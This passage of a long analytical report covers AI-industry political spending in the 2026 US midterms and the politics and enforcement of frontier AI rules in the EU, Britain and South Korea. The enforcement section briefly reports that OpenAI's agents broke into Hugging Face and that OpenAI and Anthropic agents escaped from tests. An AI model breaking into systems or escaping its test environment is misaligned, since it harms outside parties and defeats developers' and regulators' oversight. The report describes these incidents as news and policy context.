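| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
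| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit reported these spending figures and results in the week of the election. The two spending figures total $117 million, whereas the independent tracker Tech Influence Watch counted $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker's figure leaves out state contests such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. Public First's own total may also include issue advertising that doesn't count as election spending. The claim that Public First outspent its rival is therefore uncertain.

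Neither network was among the largest spenders of the year. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Musk owns an AI company, but his spending covered much more than AI policy.

### Why a high win rate can mean little

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85% of the time, and those backed by Public First won 59% of the time. This doesn't show that Leading the Future spent its money better, because a win rate counts a candidate who would have won anyway the same as one who won because of the money.

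If candidate i has probability pᵢ of winning without a network's help and qᵢ with it, the network's effect on the number of seats is

effect = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ).

A network's win rate is the share of its backed candidates who won, and it can be high even if the network's money had no effect. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 99% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money does nothing, it can expect 43.6 winners out of 48, or 91%. Suppose another network backs five near-certain winners and twelve candidates with even chances, and its money raises each of those twelve to 60%. It can expect about 12 winners out of 17, a lower rate of about 71%, but its money has added an expected 1.2 seats. The first network couldn't have gained much from its 40 safe candidates, since making them all certain to win would add only 0.4 of a seat.

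In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, much as the first network did. In late October, Sledge (2026) analyzed federal filings and race ratings in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan also reports a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Because the tally covered only those races, it need not contradict the 85% figure.

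However, a seat that is safe in November can still have a close primary. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly on races whose outcome was in doubt. In a district that always elects a Republican, a few hundred thousand dollars in a crowded primary might decide who holds the seat for twenty years. Fox News reported that Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million for three such primaries in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. But Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates, so even a primary win can be hard to attribute to the money.

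Public First's top beneficiaries included Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI and narrowly won her primary. The race was so close that the group's support could have decided it even if its effect was modest, but so could support from other groups or any other factor that moved a few votes.

### Alex Bores's primary

The networks spent more on the Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan than on any other race. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. AI-focused committees, including Public First and a group started by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent nearly $19 million in total supporting Bores, Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported. Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

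AI money favored Bores by more than two to one, so his loss can't be put down to the industry outspending his allies. But Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that Lasher also had $10 million of support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Together with Leading the Future's spending against Bores, that comes to about $18 million, so outside spending on the two sides was close to equal. Forecasters had expected Lasher to win.

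Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which advocates for AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash nearly won him the seat. The attacks may well have made Bores better known, but his supporters' $19 million must have too, and nobody can say how he would have finished if both networks had stayed out.

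The result also did little to change what Congress will do about AI. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supports a moratorium on new data centers, and promised after his win to pursue much the same AI agenda as Bores. If Leading the Future aimed to reduce the number of House votes for regulation, Lasher's win did not achieve that.

It may have wanted to send a message to other politicians instead. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg the message was that anyone who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. Lasher's experience fits this reading, because he supported the same law and Leading the Future did not target him. A legislator could conclude that voting for AI rules is safe but writing them is dangerous. That could still be effective, because Wilson's theory implies that such rules depend on a policy entrepreneur.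 If the industry deters a handful of entrepreneurs, it may not need to worry about everyone else's votes.

### South Carolina

Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive general election race. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate, though NDTV Profit reported the amount as more than $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat, in a state that usually elects Republicans easily.

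Andrews had called Graham "Data Center Darline", which suggests that ties to the AI industry had become a political liability. That doesn't show that the industry's money caused Graham's defeat. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, and one nickname isn't enough to make a Republican lose South Carolina. A few million dollars couldn't save a struggling candidate in a bad year for her party. To find out whether the support hurt her, researchers would have had to tell some voters who was paying for the advertisements and compare them with voters who didn't know.

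### Why the advertisements often left out AI

Many voters in other races could not tell from the advertisements that AI policy was the motive behind them. Leading the Future copied the strategy of the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PACs ran advertisements in 2024 on whatever issues local voters cared about. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the network planned to discuss topics like economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate in Texas, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". American Mission spent about $372,000 on the advertisement, and Gober won the nomination.

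This was sensible campaigning, because an advertisement praising AI would not have interested most voters and would have annoyed many of those who cared about the issue. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Rogelberg, AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other. Those who cared about AI were mostly worried about it. The campaign against Bores was an exception, since an early advertisement attacked state AI laws as a "chaotic patchwork".

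When an advertisement doesn't mention AI, the candidate's victory is not evidence of what voters want on AI. The candidate still knows who paid for the advertisement, so the support can create goodwill, and the candidate loses little support among voters who dislike the industry. But donors get no public commitment on AI from a candidate who never campaigned on it.

### Donors who left and winners who disagreed

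Byron Donalds, a Republican, won the Florida governorship with more than $2 million in support from Leading the Future, then came out in favor of state AI regulations that the network's funders oppose. As a second example, NDTV Profit cites Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, who called for "federal guardrails". This is weaker evidence of a break with the donors, since Leading the Future also says it wants a national framework with guardrails. McAdams and the network may disagree about how strict the rules should be, but his statement was too general to tell. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom the network also supported, stressed innovation and competitiveness, much as the network does.

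Some donors concluded that the spending was hurting them. After the Bores primary, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, facing strong objections from OpenAI's employees. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again, and he started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. According to Stan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

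Employees usually have little say over an executive's political donations, but AI researchers may have more because they are scarce and competitors would readily hire them. Conway's timing suggests a different motive. By mid-October Democrats looked likely to win Congress, which made it awkward to be associated with a network that had spent $8 million attacking a Democrat.

### Votes, access, delay or fear

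Political scientists have found little evidence that campaign money directly buys votes in Congress. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and roll-call votes. About three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected. Most of that research concerns ordinary contributions, which the law caps, so the findings may not apply to an $8 million attack campaign.

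The evidence on access is stronger. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the request described the attendees as donors instead of local constituents, senior officials took part three to four times as often. AI donors' direct gifts are consistent with seeking access. Citation Needed's *Elections* counts $108,887 from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat expected to replace him. Neither man needed help to win reelection, and a donor who cared only about which party won wouldn't have given nearly equal amounts to both.

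Delay is usually the easiest thing for an interest group to get. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found that the better-funded side won barely more often than the other, and that existing policy usually survived. Opponents need to stop a bill at only one point, such as a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, made the same point after the election, saying that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

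But delay also holds up the federal preemption that Leading the Future says it wants, because preemption requires an act of Congress. Meanwhile, states keep passing laws. The network's donors have so far avoided federal duties but failed to get rid of state ones. Delay suited them better in 2024, when no state had a frontier safety law, than it does now that three states have one.

Fear of a primary is the hardest effect to measure, because it would show up as bills that nobody introduced. In September, three months after Bores lost, 107 House Democrats signed the letter asking Johnson for a vote on AI safeguards, which is some evidence against widespread fear. But nearly all the year's primaries were over by then, and the next ones were well over a year away. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive group, said after the election that members would now be "much more frightened"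 of voters than of pro-AI spending, according to the article that NDTV Profit carried, but he has an interest in members believing that. A better test would be whether safe-seat members with early primaries in 2028 sponsor fewer strict AI bills than similar members with late ones.

### Does industry money block what experts advise?

The states provide the clearest evidence for this claim. After industry opposition, California dropped the outside audits that specialists favored, and New York cut the RAISE Act's penalties. Both changes resulted from lobbying and negotiation, and California made its change within weeks of Leading the Future's launch, before the network had spent much on any election. So companies already had considerable influence over these provisions without a super PAC.

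Other evidence fits the claim less well. Illinois adopted yearly audits over the objections of trade groups, after OpenAI and Anthropic accepted them. In Congress, companies spent heavily to get preemption but lost both times it came to a decision in 2025. Federal safety bills also stalled for reasons that had little to do with donors, such as disputes over committee jurisdiction and Democrats' expectation of winning the election. The claim also assumes that experts gave clear advice. They agreed on audits and incident reports but disagreed publicly about SB 1047, so the bill's opponents could quote respected scientists.

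Tech billionaires have also spent large sums to win favor with Trump, and his administration has done more than any super PAC to stop state AI laws. If industry money has blocked expert advice at the federal level, it most likely did so through the White House. But Trump's officials had their own reasons to oppose these laws, including competition with China, and in June the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. No public evidence shows which decisions donors influenced.

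### Does Anthropic fund rules that suit it?

*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of using safety concerns to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." This is Stigler's theory applied to AI, and the economic logic is sound, since a $2 million audit is negligible for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a startup.

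The laws Anthropic has supported mostly don't put smaller competitors at a disadvantage. The main duties in California's SB 53 spare startups and fall on Anthropic and rivals such as OpenAI and Google, which can afford them just as easily. It is more plausible that Anthropic benefits from the rules it supports in subtler ways. It already published safety plans before SB 53 required them, so the law cost it almost nothing and stopped competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less. Anthropic has also publicly supported export controls on advanced chips, which hold back its Chinese competitors.

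These rules may benefit Anthropic and still be good. A company that takes costly precautions has an honest reason to want its rivals to take them too, since otherwise it loses business for being careful. Sincerity and self-interest would lead Anthropic to the same public positions, except on a rule that burdened it more than its competitors, and there are few examples of such rules. SB 1047 came closest to a rule that seriously burdened every large developer, and Anthropic gave it qualified support while its main rivals opposed it. This is modest evidence of sincerity, though the changes Anthropic had requested also made the bill less burdensome for it.

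The same reasoning applies to Leading the Future. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI startups and in OpenAI, and a single set of light national rules would suit those companies. Their position matches their financial interests at least as closely as Anthropic's position matches its own. They may also sincerely believe that strict rules would slow useful technology and help China.

### Whether the industry's split follows party lines

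The two networks are closer on policy than their advertising suggests. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that the network supports the RAISE Act in its final, weaker form (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded Public First, said preemption would be acceptable as part of a comprehensive federal approach. The networks disagree mostly about how strict federal rules must be before states give up their own. Obernolte and Trahan are negotiating over much the same question.

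Both networks support candidates from both parties, though Leading the Future has leaned somewhat Republican and Public First somewhat Democratic. According to a July count by Citation Needed, Leading the Future had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats. It had also spent $8 million opposing a Democrat and nothing opposing a Republican. Public First has a Republican co-founder, the former congressman Chris Stewart, and backed Republicans such as Celeste Maloy of Utah, but much of its money went to the Democratic side because of the Bores race.

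A network that wants 60 votes in the Senate has good reason to keep allies in both parties, but keeping Democratic ones may get harder. According to Libnanews, the Democratic National Committee announced in November that candidates for the party's 2028 presidential nomination can take part in official debates only if they pledge to denounce certain advertisements by super PACs and nonprofits. The rule applies regardless of a group's views on AI, so it would cover advertisements by both Public First and Leading the Future. Both networks' nonprofits can still run advertisements that discuss only policy, which the rule doesn't cover.

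## Frontier AI rules under other party systems

Governments outside the United States can read the same research on frontier AI, which the International AI Safety Report summarizes for all of them. If their rules differ, the likely causes are politics, institutions and economic interests. The ozone talks allowed a similar comparison, since Britain and the United States had the same findings but wanted different treaties. Such comparisons are rough for AI because few jurisdictions have written frontier rules, later rules copy earlier ones, and a country with no frontier developer has less to lose from a strict law.

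### What parties in 33 parliaments say about AI and work

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analyzes 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual word search found 19,411 speeches that might concern AI. A language model then identified 5,317 that connected AI with work, and recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. On 538 speeches that a person had also coded, the model's labels for whether a speech concerned AI and work matched the person's about 98% of the time. The researchers withheld each speaker's party from the model, though a speech will often reveal it.

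Enabling and investing in AI made up 55% of the government responses that speakers mentioned, regulating or restricting it 22%, training 21%, and compensating people who lose out 2%. The parties divided mainly over whether to enable AI or regulate it. Radical-left speakers described AI as a threat in about nine out of ten speeches that took a clear view, and regulation was their most common response. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right speakers described it as an opportunity in 80–86% of such speeches and mostly wanted to enable it. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often but leaned toward enabling AI, while Greens saw more threat and split evenly over the response.

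The radical right's position is surprising, because other research has found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Josh Hawley's claim that AI is against the working man would be unusual coming from a radical-right party in this study.

Governing parties also spoke of AI more favorably than opposition parties did. Chueri and Törnberg estimated this gap with a model of the form

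logit(p) = α + β·G + family + country + year,

where p is the probability that a speech describes AI in a given way, such as an opportunity, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). G is 1 for a governing party and 0 for an opposition party. The other terms remove average differences between party families, countries and years. With those removed, β was positive for opportunity and for enabling AI, and negative for threat and for regulation.

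This doesn't show that taking office changes a party's view of AI, and Chueri and Törnberg don't claim that it does. Their model has no term for the individual party, so it can't distinguish a conservative party that became more positive about AI after winning an election from one that had always been positive. Following the same parties in and out of office would be a better test.

The study also looks at AI and work rather than catastrophic risk. Speeches on AI and work made up only about 0.6% of all speeches in early 2026, and the most common topic among calls for regulation was copyright and the protection of creative work, at 36%. A party that wants to protect illustrators from AI may have no position on audits of frontier models.

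### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules

In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and the elected Parliament and the 27 national governments have to approve them. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, Parliament included such duties in the negotiating position it adopted in June 2023.

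That November, France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper obtained by Reuters, they proposed codes of conduct for the models instead of binding rules. The codes would at first carry no penalties. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister then advising Mistral, campaigned publicly against the rules.

Party ideology doesn't explain this alliance well. France had a centrist president, Germany had a coalition led by Social Democrats, and Italy had a right-wing government. The interests of national industry explain it better, much as ICI's business seems to have influenced Britain's position on ozone. But Italy had no developer as prominent as Mistral, so a more general fear of falling behind may have mattered too.

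The negotiators settled in December after a final round of more than 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament got binding rules, but the strictest were reserved for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, but in 2023 it probably covered only one or two models, none of them European. Mistral therefore had some time before the strictest rules would affect it. All 27 governments approved the deal in February 2024.

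Lobbyists probably had some influence on the Act, although Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, celebrated it with the words "Democracy one, Lobby zero", as Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024) reported. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, and that Parliament's text took a similar line. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. These meetings are evidence only of access, and the lobbying failed in one important respect, because the Act imposed binding duties on models and the three governments and their companies had wanted none.

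### Votes by political group

Parliament passed the final Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The table shows the percentage of each group's voting members, including those who abstained, who voted yes on the 2023 position, the final Act and the June 2026 amendments. The 2023 figures also come from HowTheyVote.eu, and the 2026 figures come from its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

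| Political group | Position, June 2023 | Final Act, March 2024 | Amendments, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 39% | 14% | 20% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 98% | 91% | 76% |
| Socialists and Democrats | 98% | 99% | 88% |
| Renew Europe (liberals) | 91% | 90% | 84% |
| European People's Party (center-right) | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 61% | 64% | 17% |
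| Identity and Democracy (dissolved 2024) | 35% | 77% | — |
| Patriots for Europe (formed 2024) | — | — | 26% |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (formed 2024) | — | — | 0% |
| Whole Parliament | 80% | 85% | 65% |

Most members of every group except The Left voted for the final Act, including most of the nationalist right. Groups that disagree about how AI will affect workers evidently agreed on a long law that gave each of them something it wanted.

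Voters gave parties little reason to divide over AI regulation. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed a telephone survey of 1,506 people that the German government commissioned in June 2023. They estimated support for legal requirements on AI at 94% among people intending to vote for the left and 88% among those intending to vote for the right. The question was easy to agree with, and only about 23% of respondents had heard of the EU's planned rules. Among people who saw AI as an opportunity, including those who also saw it as a risk, political preference had no direct link to support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found in their seven-country experiment that ideology made no difference to support for government rules.

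### The code of practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but it leaves the details to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to chair the drafting, and hundreds of companies, researchers and civil society groups sent comments. Under the safety chapter of the final version, published in July 2025, developers should write a risk framework, decide in advance which risks are unacceptable, and usually bring in outside evaluators.

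Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it is based on are mandatory. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

This is perhaps the best case for Haas's theory in AI policy. Officials faced a technical problem they couldn't solve themselves and asked a network of specialists to write the answer. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report and sits on the panel that advises the AI Office, so one small network has advised several governments. Yet the experts filled in the details of duties that politicians had already agreed on, and several large developers had published similar risk frameworks. As in California, the experts' advice largely matched what companies were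 already doing.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act. Parliament adopted its opening position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Talks with the governments failed in April but succeeded in May. By June support had fallen to 423 votes, with 57 against and 174 abstentions.

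Conservative and nationalist groups in the European Parliament thought the changes did too little to lighten the rules, while the Greens and The Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Most Greens still voted for the changes. They wanted the new ban on apps that create fake nude images of real people, and without a deal the rules for high-risk uses would have taken effect in August, before the technical standards for complying with them were ready.

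Supporters described the same text in ways that suited their parties. In EVP-Pressedienst's *Kircher/Mandl* (2026), two Austrian members of the European People's Party welcomed a deregulation package. One of them, Lukas Mandl, cited that week's US restrictions on Anthropic's models as a reason for Europe to build more AI of its own. The Socialists' negotiator, Kristian Vigenin, stressed that the text kept strong protections for fundamental rights, according to Fakti.bg's *Европейският парламент одобри гаранции за защита на гражданите*.

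Nationality mattered as well as party. Of the 73 French members who voted, 57 abstained. France's far-right lists won 35 seats in 2024, so at least 22 of the abstentions came from other parties, whose groups mostly voted yes.

The amendments didn't delay the duties on frontier developers. The table shows what applies in December 2026.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| All general-purpose models: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
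| Systemic-risk models: evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Chatbots identify themselves as AI, and users label deepfakes | In force since August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | In force since August 2026 for new systems and December 2 for older ones |
| Ban on systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | In force since December 2 |
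| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | Delayed to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | Delayed to August 2028 |

Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply. The Commission can fine companies that breach the duties for models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to take a model off the market, a power that none of the three American state laws gives regulators.

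### Enforcement after the Hugging Face break-in

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Later that month the office sent its first formal requests for information, asking developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

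In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If so, stricter reporting deadlines would help only a little, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

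The Act may not cover these incidents. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market, not to those in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide. California's reporting duty has a similar gap.

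American elections may affect how firmly the EU enforces its own law. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic to open in December or January, although the Commission says it has so far only asked questions. The Commission's caution may be partly diplomatic. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to make it pay. According to a Financial Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission now hopes that the midterms have weakened him enough to make a global agreement on AI more likely.

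The same newsletter describes an open letter from researchers, two members of Parliament and several advocacy groups. The signatories warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The AI Office does have a panel of 60 independent experts, which advised it on the requests for information.

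### Britain built expertise and postponed the law

Unlike the EU, Britain has relied on voluntary testing of frontier models rather than binding rules. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after giving its predecessor £100 million. The institute hired researchers from leading laboratories and tests frontier models before release, with the developers' agreement. The Conservatives accepted that binding rules would eventually be necessary but thought it too early to write them.

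Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The party won a large majority in the House of Commons, and the new government's first legislative program repeated the aim more vaguely, without naming a bill. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to serious threats. The Guardian reported that month that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. By June 2025 they planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and didn't expect to introduce it before 2026.

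Labour faced no filibuster or presidential veto and held more than 400 of the 650 seats, so Krehbiel's theory would predict a law if the government had wanted one. A lack of expert advice isn't a plausible explanation either, since the government employed some of the best-informed testers in the world. Ministers seem to have decided that investment and good relations with Washington mattered more than legislation. Labour's change of tone fits Chueri and Törnberg's finding about governing parties. It also avoids the main weakness of their comparison, because it involves one party before and after an election. But it is a single case, and Trump's return to office changed the situation at the same time.

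The institute survived a change of government, as its American counterpart did. British experts have kept their jobs and their access to models under both main parties.

### South Korea's near-unanimous law

South Korea's AI Basic Act shows that bitter rivals can pass a broad AI law together. The National Assembly approved it on December 26, 2024, by 260 votes to 1, with three abstentions, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. Yoon's People Power Party held 108 of the 300 seats, so at least 68 of its members must have voted for the law.

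The law took effect in January 2026. It supports the AI industry and requires labels for AI-generated content, sets duties for high-impact uses, and mandates risk management for models trained above a computing threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. Both parties could easily support the law because it subsidizes the industry and its penalties are light, so the vote is weak evidence of how they would treat a strict one.

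### Steadier rules or different bargains

The EU's requirements for frontier models have so far survived a parliamentary election, a campaign to cut regulation and threats from the US government, whereas Biden's reporting requirement ended when he left office. A federal statute would be a fairer comparison, because a president can revoke an executive order alone, while changing the AI Act takes a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and the agreement of most national governments.

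Having many parties may have helped in a more limited way. The center-right and the three groups to its right held 377 of Parliament's 718 seats in June 2026, enough to pass much deeper cuts to the Act if they had voted together. The center-right instead bargained with the Socialists, liberals and Greens, which kept most of the Act intact. That result depended on the center-right's choice of partners, which could change.

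The 2026 amendments also gave some companies more time than others. Parliament and the governments allowed another 16 months for companies that use AI for purposes such as hiring, many of them European businesses with support in every party. They gave no extra time to frontier developers, most of which are American. As with ozone and climate, caution was easier when it cost domestic businesses less. If Mistral or another European company reached the frontier, France might well ask to delay the duties on frontier developers too.

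The evidence for steadier rules under multiparty government is therefore weak. Britain's single-party governments were just as consistent, although their policy was not to legislate, and South Korea's two main parties agreed at the first vote despite their hostility. The European Commission has not yet fined anyone for breaching the AI Act's frontier duties, and Ursula von der Leyen has led it since before it proposed the Act. It is unknown how a different president would use the power to fine an American developer or withdraw its model.
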